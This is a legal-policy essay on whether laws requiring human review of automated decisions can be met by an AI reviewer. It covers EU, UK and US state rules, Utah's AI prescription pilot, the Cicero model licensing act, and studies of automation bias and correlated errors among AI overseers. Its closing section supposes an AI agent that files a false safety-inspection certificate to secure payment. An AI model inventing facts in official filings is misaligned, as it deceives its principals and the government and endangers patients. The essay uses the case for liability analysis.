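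The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between an AI system's provider and its deployer. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to design it so that "natural persons" can oversee it effectively, including by understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority.

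An AI system cannot hold that post, since it is not a natural person. But neither article generally requires the human to look at every output. One employee could be the legal overseer of a system that makes thousands of decisions a day and let a second AI system choose which ones to examine, so that the second system did most of the reviewing.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a watch list. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent natural persons have "separately verified and confirmed" it. An AI system cannot be either of them. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum uses on the ground that the requirement is disproportionate, although a false match there can lead to an arrest. Under the Act's preamble, one of the two people may be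 the system's operator. Article 14(5) does not expressly require the deployer to hide the first person's answer from the second, so the first answer may influence the second.

Nobody has to comply with these articles yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the AI part of the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It moves the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The dates in the negotiated draft are 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include hiring and remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*).

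### Britain's power to declare that a human was involved

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them, let people respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

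The word "human" excludes an AI reviewer, and "meaningful" excludes an employee who approves everything. But the Act also inserted Article 22D, which lets a minister write deeming clauses by making regulations about when there "is, or is not, to be taken to be" meaningful human involvement. A minister could protect people by declaring that someone who approves decisions in batches is not meaningfully involved, but could also try to declare that a human was meaningfully involved if they approved the AI reviewer's design but saw none of its decisions.

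Parliament would have to approve the regulations, and a court could still strike them down if they defeated the Act's purpose. The government would argue that a power to deem something true would be pointless if it covered only things that were already true. A court following *Fowler* might accept that argument in borderline cases, such as when a human reviews a sample, and reject it where no human took part.

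### Insurance denials reserved for clinicians

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. A growing number of states restrict their use of AI to refuse. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, and Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) give different lists of the year's new laws on insurers' use of AI, but together they cover nine states. Earlier laws appear in the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). The states use noticeably different wording:

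- **Not the only basis.** Nebraska's 2025 law prevents an AI algorithm from being the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity.
- **A professional's approval.** Georgia, from January 2027, will let AI take part in decisions but require a licensed healthcare provider to review and approve a denial. Washington allows only licensed or qualified health professionals to make one.
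- **Independent judgment.** Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Utah's law, also due in January 2027, requires a judgment separate from the AI system's recommendation.
- **No part in the denial.** Texas forbids an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", though it can do administrative work and detect fraud.

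Nebraska's wording leaves an insurer the most room to argue that AI review is enough. If two AI systems from different companies both recommend a denial, the insurer could argue that neither was the sole basis. The word "sole" invites this argument, but a court should reject it because the legislature was evidently worried about denials that no person had considered. The Texas wording prevents the argument, because an AI reviewer that confirmed a denial would arguably be partly making it, though one that could only overturn denials would not.

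Later legislation could weaken Georgia's clause. If the state adopted a law like the Cicero bill and licensed companies to provide care through AI, an insurer could argue that such a company was a licensed healthcare provider and could approve denials. If that argument succeeded, a law intended to improve access to doctors would also remove the human from insurance decisions.

| Clause | What excludes an AI reviewer | Where room remains |
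|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "Human intervention" | The human may consult an AI system |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "Natural persons" | No general duty to check every output |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | "At least two natural persons" | Law can exempt some police and border uses |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "Meaningful human involvement" | A minister can declare what counts |
| Nebraska's insurance law | Nothing explicit in the sole-basis rule | An insurer may call a second AI system another basis |
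| Arizona's insurance law | The medical director's individual review | The director may read the AI's recommendation first |

Most of the laws protect patients only against refusals or reduced payment, much as Australia's visa programs could grant visas but not refuse them. Indiana's 2026 law covers "downcoding", in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Insurers may not downcode a claim solely on the basis of AI unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's record. The law also bars doctors from using AI to submit claims without human review. Illinois has passed a downcoding law that takes effect in 2028.

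Maryland relies more on statistics. Under a law in force since June 2026, insurers must report their denials every quarter, including the type of service and whether they used AI. The insurance commissioner can investigate a significant rise. These figures might expose superficial reviews better than signatures do, because a sudden jump in denials would appear in the reports even if a doctor had signed every one.

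### Reviews that lasted 1.2 seconds

Long before most of these laws, the large American insurer Cigna showed how little a clinician's review can involve. According to a ProPublica investigation published in March 2023, a Cigna program compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the company would cover for it. When they did not match, a company doctor could reject the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied around 60,000 claims in a month.

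Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine items. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care. This makes the case less serious than a refusal to authorise surgery, but the patients could still be billed. The company expected only about 5 percent of them to appeal.

The doctors were real and licensed, so the process met a requirement for a doctor's signature. Arizona's requirement to review each denial "individually" seems aimed at this practice, but a doctor who opened each file for ten seconds might still claim to comply.

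The legal scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that careless companies are only part of the problem. He surveyed 41 policies and found that most assumed people could oversee the algorithms, although research suggested they could not. He thought the policies also did harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies blame frontline reviewers when something went wrong. He proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

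Green's proposal could weaken the case for human review, because an agency that must prove its reviewers catch errors may find that software catches more.

### How often people catch the machine's errors

Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system built to be fair and others from one that discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow it. This casts doubt on the AI Act's reliance on human overseers to protect people's rights.

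Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the same year. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those who received correct advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Article 14 of the AI Act tries to counter over-reliance by keeping overseers aware of the tendency, but these doctors' training had already given them good reason to be aware of it.

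The design of the reviewer's task also affects how many errors are caught. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling exercise. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An insurer could therefore weaken human review without telling reviewers to accept the AI's denials, by requiring a written explanation when they reverse a denial but not when they uphold one.

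Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could ask an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

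These studies probably don't measure how a medical director performs at work. A professional can lose a licence, while the puzzle-solvers had little at stake. On the other hand, the doctors in Pakistan saw errors in half their cases, and a reviewer whose system is wrong once in 200 cases could much more easily stop checking. Human review can still help, as when people corrected many of Michigan's false fraud accusations. But a law that merely requires a human to review the machine's output doesn't ensure that the human will notice its mistakes.

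### Whether a second machine would do better

The simplest argument for an AI reviewer is that it reads the whole file every time, without the boredom a person would feel after 10,000 claims, and costs little to run. OpenAI tested a similar idea in 2024 by training a model to criticise computer code. The model caught more deliberately inserted bugs than the company's paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Models have improved greatly since then.

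A large Swedish trial offers stronger evidence, because it measured what happened to real patients. Normally, two radiologists examine each mammogram. The trial, MASAI, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this method or to one in which software scored each scan's risk, and only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists while the rest went to one. The software also marked suspicious areas. Results published in 2025 showed that 29 percent more cancers were detected in the AI group, with 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. Final results in 2026 showed that women in the AI group were no more likely to develop cancer between screenings, which suggests that the new method did not miss dangerous tumours more often.

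MASAI supports replacing the second radiologist with software in most cases, but not replacing both, because at least one radiologist still examined every scan. Few systems that review insurance claims or loan applications have gone through a comparable trial.

The main technical objection to an AI reviewer is that it may make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, well above chance. Errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but they were also strongly correlated between the most accurate models from different developers. An insurer therefore cannot fully solve the problem by buying its reviewer from another company.

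*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias. Models grading other models gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. Mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable. A more capable AI reviewer will therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may be errors the first system also made.

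Suppose one AI system decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A second system with the same error rate then decides the same claims without seeing the first system's answers.

| | If their errors were independent | If they share 40 errors |
|---|---|---|
| First system's errors that the second exposes | 90 | 60 |
| Errors that both systems make | 10 | 40 |
| Correct decisions that the second wrongly disputes | 90 | 60 |
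| Claims on which they disagree | 180 | 120 |

A claim can only be paid or denied, so two systems that are both wrong give the same answer and the mistake stays hidden. Someone who assumed their errors were independent would expect 10 hidden mistakes when there were really 40. This weakens the case for the AI reviewer but does not defeat it, because even with correlated errors the reviewer exposes 60 mistakes, while a doctor who signs without reading exposes none.

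An AI reviewer compares less favourably with a careful doctor, but only if the doctor decides independently. A doctor who sees the first system's answer before reading the file may adopt its errors, as many of the doctors in Pakistan apparently did. Human reviewers' errors can therefore be correlated with the first system's too. Employers can reduce this problem by hiding the system's recommendation until the reviewer has reached a view. Few of the clauses expressly require this, though Utah's demand for a separate judgment comes close.

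In the example, somebody also has to resolve the 120 disagreements, and a human could concentrate on those. This is probably the best use of an AI reviewer, but it needs enough staff. If Cigna's program had sent the same share of its 300,000 denials to doctors, they would have had 36,000 disputed claims to review. The 100 hours they actually spent would have allowed ten seconds for each.

### A different kind of judge

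Some supporters of human review would object to an AI reviewer even if its errors were completely independent of the first system's. They think the clause is meant to bring in a different kind of judge, not just a second opinion, partly because of what a human can notice. For example, a woman who was denied a loan because she missed payments while in hospital wants a reviewer who will understand why her hospital stay matters. But a current language model may be able to weigh her explanation, so this reason for insisting on a human is weaker than it was when the EU wrote Article 22.

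Appeals give some idea of what a second review can achieve when the person affected takes part. In 2023, patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public insurance for older people, appealed fewer than 12 percent of prior authorization refusals. According to the health research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80 percent of the refusals appealed. Patients presumably appealed their strongest cases, and doctors often sent in missing documents, so most of the other refusals may have been correct. But the figures suggest that a reviewer who receives new information can do much more than one who rereads the same file, which is a reason to let people respond whether the reviewer is a human or an AI.

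The studies of correlated errors cannot test the rest of the claim. If Article 22 entitles people to put their case to another human, an AI reviewer does not provide that, however accurate it is. The wording supports this view because it lists human intervention separately from the right to contest the decision. An organisation that offered only an excellent automated appeal would satisfy the right to contest but not the requirement for human intervention. Still, the entitlement does little for people if the human reviewer has 1.2 seconds and no practical power to disagree.

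A human reviewer can also tell outsiders what happened. ProPublica learned how Cigna's process worked partly from former Cigna doctors, one of whom said that denying 50 claims took about ten seconds. An AI reviewer could keep a far more complete record of every denial, but the insurer would control that record, and the AI could not leave the company and speak to reporters.

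## AI as a licensed clinician

Human review clauses keep a clinician involved even when software does most of the work. Some American lawmakers would let software act as the clinician. A bill in Congress would widen the definition of a prescriber, Utah has agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against one company, and the Cicero Institute's model act would license companies that run clinical AI. These three approaches differ in how they treat a doctor's other duties.

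### One sentence in federal drug law

Under federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". States decide who qualifies. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), introduced by Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, would amend the law to include AI in that phrase if a state statute authorises the AI to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the AI itself. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

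That sentence solves the pharmacist's problem, because filling an AI system's prescription would no longer break federal law. It doesn't address a prescriber's other duties. A doctor who prescribes a blood thinner also has to check the patient's kidney function, warn about bleeding, answer the pharmacist's questions and record the reasons for the prescription. These duties come mostly from state law, so the bill's supporters can fairly reply that Congress would only be removing a federal obstacle. But if a state authorised the AI in an equally short sentence, the AI could lawfully prescribe without anyone clearly owing those duties.

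FDA approval could weaken an injured patient's position. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. A patient harmed by such a device can still sue a doctor who used it carelessly. If the device is also the prescriber, there may be no doctor to sue, and the manufacturer could argue that *Riegel* protects it. A court might hold that careless prescribing is malpractice even when a device does it, but the bill doesn't address this. The problem may be rare, since most medical software goes through a lighter review that doesn't generally give manufacturers this protection.

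### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah moved ahead of Congress with a 2024 statute that lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025, the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system answers health questions and now also renews prescriptions. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce presented the pilot as the first of its kind in the country.

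The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed text despite its title, sets out the procedure:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription with a different dose.
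3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor.

The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists about 190 drugs, many of them familiar long-term treatments such as blood pressure pills, contraceptives and antidepressants. Some are sold without a prescription. But it also includes flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a habit-forming barbiturate. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, considers most of the drugs low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The state has since removed one drug from the list.

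Legally, the agreement is mostly a promise by Utah's licensing division not to take action over unlicensed practice if Doctronic keeps to the terms. It also contains deeming clauses. State telehealth law requires a provider to take a history and look for reasons not to prescribe, and it restricts prescribing based solely on a history that the patient supplies. The AI "shall be considered in compliance" with both rules if it follows Doctronic's approved procedure. For the first rule, this is close to the truth, because the system does ask the questions. The deeming matters more for the second, because a patient's answers to a chatbot look very much like a history that the patient supplied. The agreement drops the duty to give patients access to their medical records, although Doctronic promises to log every decision.

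A renewal can also name a human prescriber. The division will not discipline a Doctronic clinician for "being the named prescriber" of a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as the clinician does not interact directly with a patient or another provider. Like the court crier in a common recovery, this person can fill the role without doing its work. The condition creates a bad incentive, because a named prescriber who phones a confused patient or answers a pharmacist's question seems to lose the protection. The division's promise also does not bind patients, who keep all their legal remedies and could sue a clinician who had never seen their file.

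Utah cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on federal regulators choosing not to intervene, and a later administration could reverse that choice.

### What the first results show

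Doctronic must pass through three phases. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the fact. After that, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10 percent sample, which would be a much weaker check than the agreement requires.

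The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The sample was small, but applying the reported rates to 1,000 requests shows what they mean:

| AI's recommendation | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | The first doctor wanted more information, but a second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Do not renew | The doctor agreed | 193 |
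| Do not renew | The doctor thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. The state also reported a figure of 97 percent, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it, so a second review could only raise the score. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they may have leaned towards the system's answer, as doctors did in the Pakistani trial. However, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, 91 percent may be close to the highest score any prescriber could get. The slides describe the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild. An outside evaluation has begun.

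Doctronic's agreement lists agreement rates among its benchmarks but sets no minimum. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet that standard if the state calculated them the same way.

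Evidence of benefit is weaker. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence that patients were better off. Most measures of benefit apply to the pilot's later phases. A third-party report identified possible weaknesses when people deliberately misuse the system, though the office thought the pilot's guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every renewal.

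### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment, because patients may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

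The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that doctors had vetted the plan, that a physician currently reviewed every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. It also objected that the board members had not acted at a public meeting.

The reply was sound about the first phase but did not address the main issue, which is what happens when doctors see only a sample. The board's argument also assumes a more careful process than many patients get. Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient, while Doctronic's system asks about side effects every time. However, a doctor may know the patient or have the full record. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026)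 examined whether to require access to those records, and the later slides list stronger requirements among the pilot's improvements. The office and the board now have a joint working group.

Utah has meanwhile gone beyond renewals. Nolla Health announced on 5 October that the state had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions, including for acne (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*). This weakens the original safeguard that a human had already chosen the drug. Mello had warned that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists a pilot by August AI and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Doctronic's original 12 months ended in late October, so its pilot can continue only under a new agreement or an extension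 of up to a year.

### What the Cicero act does with each duty

A waiver lasts a year or two and covers one company. The 17 August 2026 version of the Cicero Institute's model act would create a permanent type of health care provider. The company would hold the licence. At one level, a human clinician would supervise the AI and could intervene, and at the highest level, the AI would diagnose and prescribe without anyone reviewing each case. At both levels, the AI could prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances.

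Iowa's version, House Study Bill 766, did not pass in 2026. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) posted a nearly identical text as a member's draft, which becomes official policy only if ALEC's board approves it.

The August text deals with far more of a doctor's duties than H.R. 238 does:

| Doctor's duty | What happens when the AI is fully autonomous | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the standard of care | The company must match a reasonable human specialist | Moved |
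| Put the patient first | The company owes loyalty, but can meet it by disclosing its ties when it recommends an affiliate | Moved and reduced |
| Keep information confidential | The company is deemed a health care provider for privacy law | Moved |
| Pay for careless harm | The company pays, with a cap on some damages during the trial period | Moved and reduced |
| Account for a past decision | The company stores its software's logic for two years, with an exemption for inaccessible models | Moved and reduced |
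| Answer to a professional board | The company answers to the head of the state licensing division | Moved |
| Continue care or arrange a replacement | A company that closes must transfer patients' data within 72 hours, but nobody has to treat them | Reduced |
| Dispense and administer drugs | People and entities already authorised to do so | Kept |
| Report suspected child abuse | No provision | Unsettled |

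Unlike H.R. 238, the act specifies who is responsible. A provider–patient relationship arises when a patient reasonably relies on the service, and the company then owes a professional duty and can be sued. Holding the company to the standard of a human specialist is sensible at first, but if AI becomes much safer than doctors, a company could let its system deteriorate to the human level without breaching that standard.

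The child abuse entry is unsettled because the clause deeming the company a health care provider applies only for listed purposes, and abuse reporting is not among them. The listed purposes include privacy, credentialing and reimbursement. Including reimbursement might help an insurer that wanted such a company to approve its denials. Some states require every person to report abuse, so the company may be covered there, but others name particular professions. The omission matters because someone might describe a child's injuries to a chatbot and to no human clinician.

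#### Loyalty

The New York court that refused to let a company practise law in 1910 feared that the company's lawyers would obey its directors instead of the client. The Cicero act addresses this risk by placing the duty of loyalty on the company itself, which must act "solely in the best clinical interest of the patient". The act also bans advertising during a consultation. The company faces scrutiny that few human doctors do. Regulators can audit its referrals, and if a suspiciously high share goes to an affiliate, the company is presumed to have steered patients unlawfully unless it shows otherwise.

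The duty is weaker when the company recommends a pharmacy or specialist that it has a financial tie to. Disclosing the tie then satisfies the duty of loyalty, even if a human doctor might reasonably have chosen differently. A separate clause in the act still requires some objective advantage for the patient, such as a lower price, but it counts "enhanced convenience through vertical integration" as an advantage, which almost any company that owns a pharmacy could claim. Federal law is stricter with doctors. It generally forbids them to refer Medicare patients for certain services, such as laboratory tests, to a business in which they have a financial interest, even if they disclose that interest.

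#### Money for injured patients

The company must carry malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients. The act's example is $1 million for each occurrence and $3 million in total. This is an improvement on the rules for doctors in many states, which do not require insurance. Unlike a doctor's mistake, which usually hurts one patient, a software error can recur in thousands of consultations. If 300 injured patients shared $3 million, each would receive $10,000, so the regulator needs to take the adjustment for patient numbers seriously.

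A surety bond of at least $50,000 must cover claims and failures that the insurance does not. The regulator can also seize the bond to pay for an orderly shutdown, so if a company goes bankrupt, the cost of moving patients' records might reduce the money left for their claims.

During the trial period, which normally lasts at least two years, the act caps damages for pain and other non-economic harm at an amount each state chooses. The cap protects only companies that substantially comply with the act, and it does not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct. Many states already cap such damages for doctors, so a similar cap would give AI companies no special advantage, but a lower one would make patients bear more of the risk when regulators know least about the system. Children and retired people would lose most, because they have little lost income to claim.

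#### The medical director

Every company with a supervised or autonomous licence must appoint a physician as medical director to oversee safety, quality and the rules for passing cases to humans. Under the act, holding the post does not by itself count as practising medicine on individual patients or create liability for what the AI does.

That is fair to the director, who could not review thousands of consultations and would otherwise be easy to blame. But the act makes the director responsible for safety without expressly granting the power to stop the service. A director who discovered a dangerous fault might have to choose between persuading the company's executives to act and resigning.

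#### Records that someone else holds

The company must save a "Clinical Logic Snapshot" of every version of its software, including the model's weights and the instructions it received, so investigators can replay a decision. If the company built the software itself, the snapshot could be better evidence than a doctor's notes.

The requirement does not cover components that the company cannot access, and the act gives general-purpose language models from other companies as an example. A start-up that builds its service on such a model would save its own instructions but not the model, which did most of the reasoning. If the model's developer later changed or withdrew it, nobody could replay the consultation. The exemption is understandable because a small company cannot force a large developer to hand over its model's weights, but it could exempt the systems whose decisions are hardest to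 explain.

Two years may also be too short a time to keep evidence. After a company closes, the act requires insurance to remain available for the whole malpractice time limit plus one year. The drafters therefore expected claims to arrive after a company could lawfully have deleted the evidence.

### A licence by default

The regulator has 30 days to say whether an application is complete. If it misses that deadline, the application is "deemed complete", and the regulator then has 90 days to decide, which a research ethics review can extend by 30 days. If the regulator misses the second deadline too, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once its designated official swears that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. The licence lasts 90 days or until the regulator decides.

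An AI system could therefore start treating patients about four months after the application, even if no official had examined it. The official who swears that the system is safe need not be a doctor. That official risks prosecution for perjury, but a conviction requires proof that they knew the statement was false. Restrictions such as a limit on patient numbers apply only if the regulator imposes them, and a regulator too busy to decide the application may not have done so.

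Companies are right to complain about delay, because an agency can block a product indefinitely by never answering. But agencies also often miss deadlines because they are overworked. Utah's office, for example, told the medical board it had about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate. A court order requiring a decision would deal with the delay without licensing a system that nobody had checked.

The act also makes later restrictions difficult. Any rule that materially narrows what licensed AI may do needs substantial evidence of a safety risk and the votes of six of the nine advisory board members. Four members can therefore block it, and only four of the nine seats are reserved for health care professionals. The regulator can loosen the rules without a similar majority. Even a limit on patient numbers can be exceeded when a physician attests that the patient lives in an area with a shortage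 of doctors or meets another test of high need. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

### Shortages and the objections of doctors and nurses

The Cicero Institute makes the best argument for the act, which is that people will use AI for medical advice whatever legislators do, so the choice is between regulated and unregulated services. A patient who relies on a general chatbot has no clinician to hold responsible, no guaranteed malpractice insurance and no provision for an orderly shutdown of the service. The act would also let a rural patient get a prescription from a regulated AI service, whereas a general chatbot cannot lawfully prescribe.

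Easier prescription renewals could help more patients get their medicines. Mello explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that pharmacists generally cannot renew prescriptions and that doctors are not paid for renewing them by email. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients do not take their medicines, and attributed about 30 percent of the problem to difficulties in obtaining them. Those difficulties include drug prices, which easier renewals would not change, so the benefit is probably much smaller than his figures suggest.

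Doctors' main objection is about judgment. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that decisions without a physician's oversight put patients at risk because medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability". The act addresses accountability well by naming a company that patients can sue. Whether an AI system has enough judgment is an empirical question. The Utah results are encouraging, but they come from cases where a doctor still had the final say. Context is harder to account for when the system has only what the patient tells it and what a prescription database contains. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the medical board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight, but did not ask it to oppose AI altogether.

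Another objection concerns consent. The institute promises in its overview to preserve patients' right to human review, but the act gives that right only to patients of supervised AI, who may have to pay for it or wait. Patients of fully autonomous AI are told they can seek care from a human provider elsewhere. That helps little in a county without doctors, where the act is supposed to do the most good. Supporters can reply that these patients have no human review now, and that a competent AI is better than nothing.

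National Nurses United, the largest union of American nurses, asserted in its 2024 principles a right to person-to-person care and a right for nurses to exercise their own judgment. The act partly protects the first right, because only people or entities that state law already authorises may administer drugs. So a nurse could still be at the bedside, carrying out the AI's orders.

A nurse's judgment is less secure, because the act forbids other licensing boards to adopt rules that have the "purpose or effect" of restricting or conditioning reliance on licensed AI. Suppose the system orders ten times the normal dose and a nurse gives it without question. Nurses have a duty to challenge orders that seem unsafe, so she would normally face discipline. She could now argue that the nursing board was punishing her for relying on a licensed provider. The board should win, since the act preserves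 its power over nurses' "independent professional conduct". But if the board required all nurses to double-check an AI system's orders before giving a drug, the company that provides the system could challenge the rule as a condition on using its service.

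## Duties that depend on intent, punishment or conscience

A nursing board can hold a nurse responsible for giving ten times the normal dose because she should have known better, has a licence to lose and could have refused the order. Software can take over her task without acquiring her knowledge, fear of discipline or conscience. A deeming clause can treat the task as done, but it cannot supply these qualities, and some rules only work if a person believed something, had something to lose or was free to refuse.

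### One false certificate

Suppose a contractor is building a hospital for the federal government. To collect a payment of $400,000, it must certify that an engineer has inspected the fireproofing. The contractor's AI agent files such forms under the electronic signature of the site manager, who authorised it to do so. The agent finds no inspection report, emails the engineer twice and gets no reply. It files the certificate anyway, and the government pays. Nobody has inspected the fireproofing, no human has read the certificate, and nobody told the agent to lie.

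A human who did this knowingly would probably have committed a crime, but each offence requires a mental element, meaning a particular knowledge, intent or belief. Perjury requires a sworn statement that the speaker does not believe, and criminal fraud generally requires an intent to deceive. The site manager had no belief about the inspection. Courts can convict a company by attributing its employees' knowledge to it, but here no employee knew the certificate was false. The agent had the relevant information, but prosecutors cannot charge it because it is not a legal person.

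An attribution clause would not fill this gap. It would treat the agent's false statement as the manager's, but prosecutors would still have no human who knew it was false. Deeming the manager to know whatever the agent knew would be as harsh as doing the same to a chief executive who certifies accounts.

Legal rules with less demanding mental-state requirements are easier to apply when an AI agent does a person's job. Under the federal False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its loss, reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. A contractor that let an AI agent certify safety inspections might be liable if it knew that such agents sometimes invent facts and still didn't check the agent's work. The recklessness would be in the human decision to use the agent that way, so a court would not have to decide what the agent believed.

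### Inferring intent from conduct

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can go further without deciding whether machines have minds. Judges already infer a person's intent from conduct and hold people to what their words reasonably appear to mean. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, using five factors:

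| Factor | The false certificate |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative: how far the system went beyond its instructions | Nobody told the agent to invent an inspection |
| Goal persistence: whether it adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing its objective | It still sought payment after two unanswered emails |
| Inducement of reliance: whether its design leads people to trust it | The certificate looked like one that a human had checked |
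| Opacity: whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted | This depends on what the contractor recorded |
| Deployment context: whether the setting is dangerous or the people affected are vulnerable | Patients could die in a fire |

A court could therefore treat the statement as an intentional falsehood in a civil case. Gervais and Nay would hold the contractor responsible, because they attribute the system's conduct to the humans or companies behind it and treat the AI as "the means of attribution, not its target".

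The first factor creates a difficulty because the further an agent departs from its instructions, the easier it is to call its conduct intentional, but the less its user intended the result. Gervais and Nay answer that anyone who delegates discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it. That answer is fair for deciding who should repay $400,000, but less convincing for deciding whether the contractor committed fraud, since such a finding could make it lose future government work. Many insurance policies also exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so calling the statement intentional could leave less money for anyone injured in a fire.

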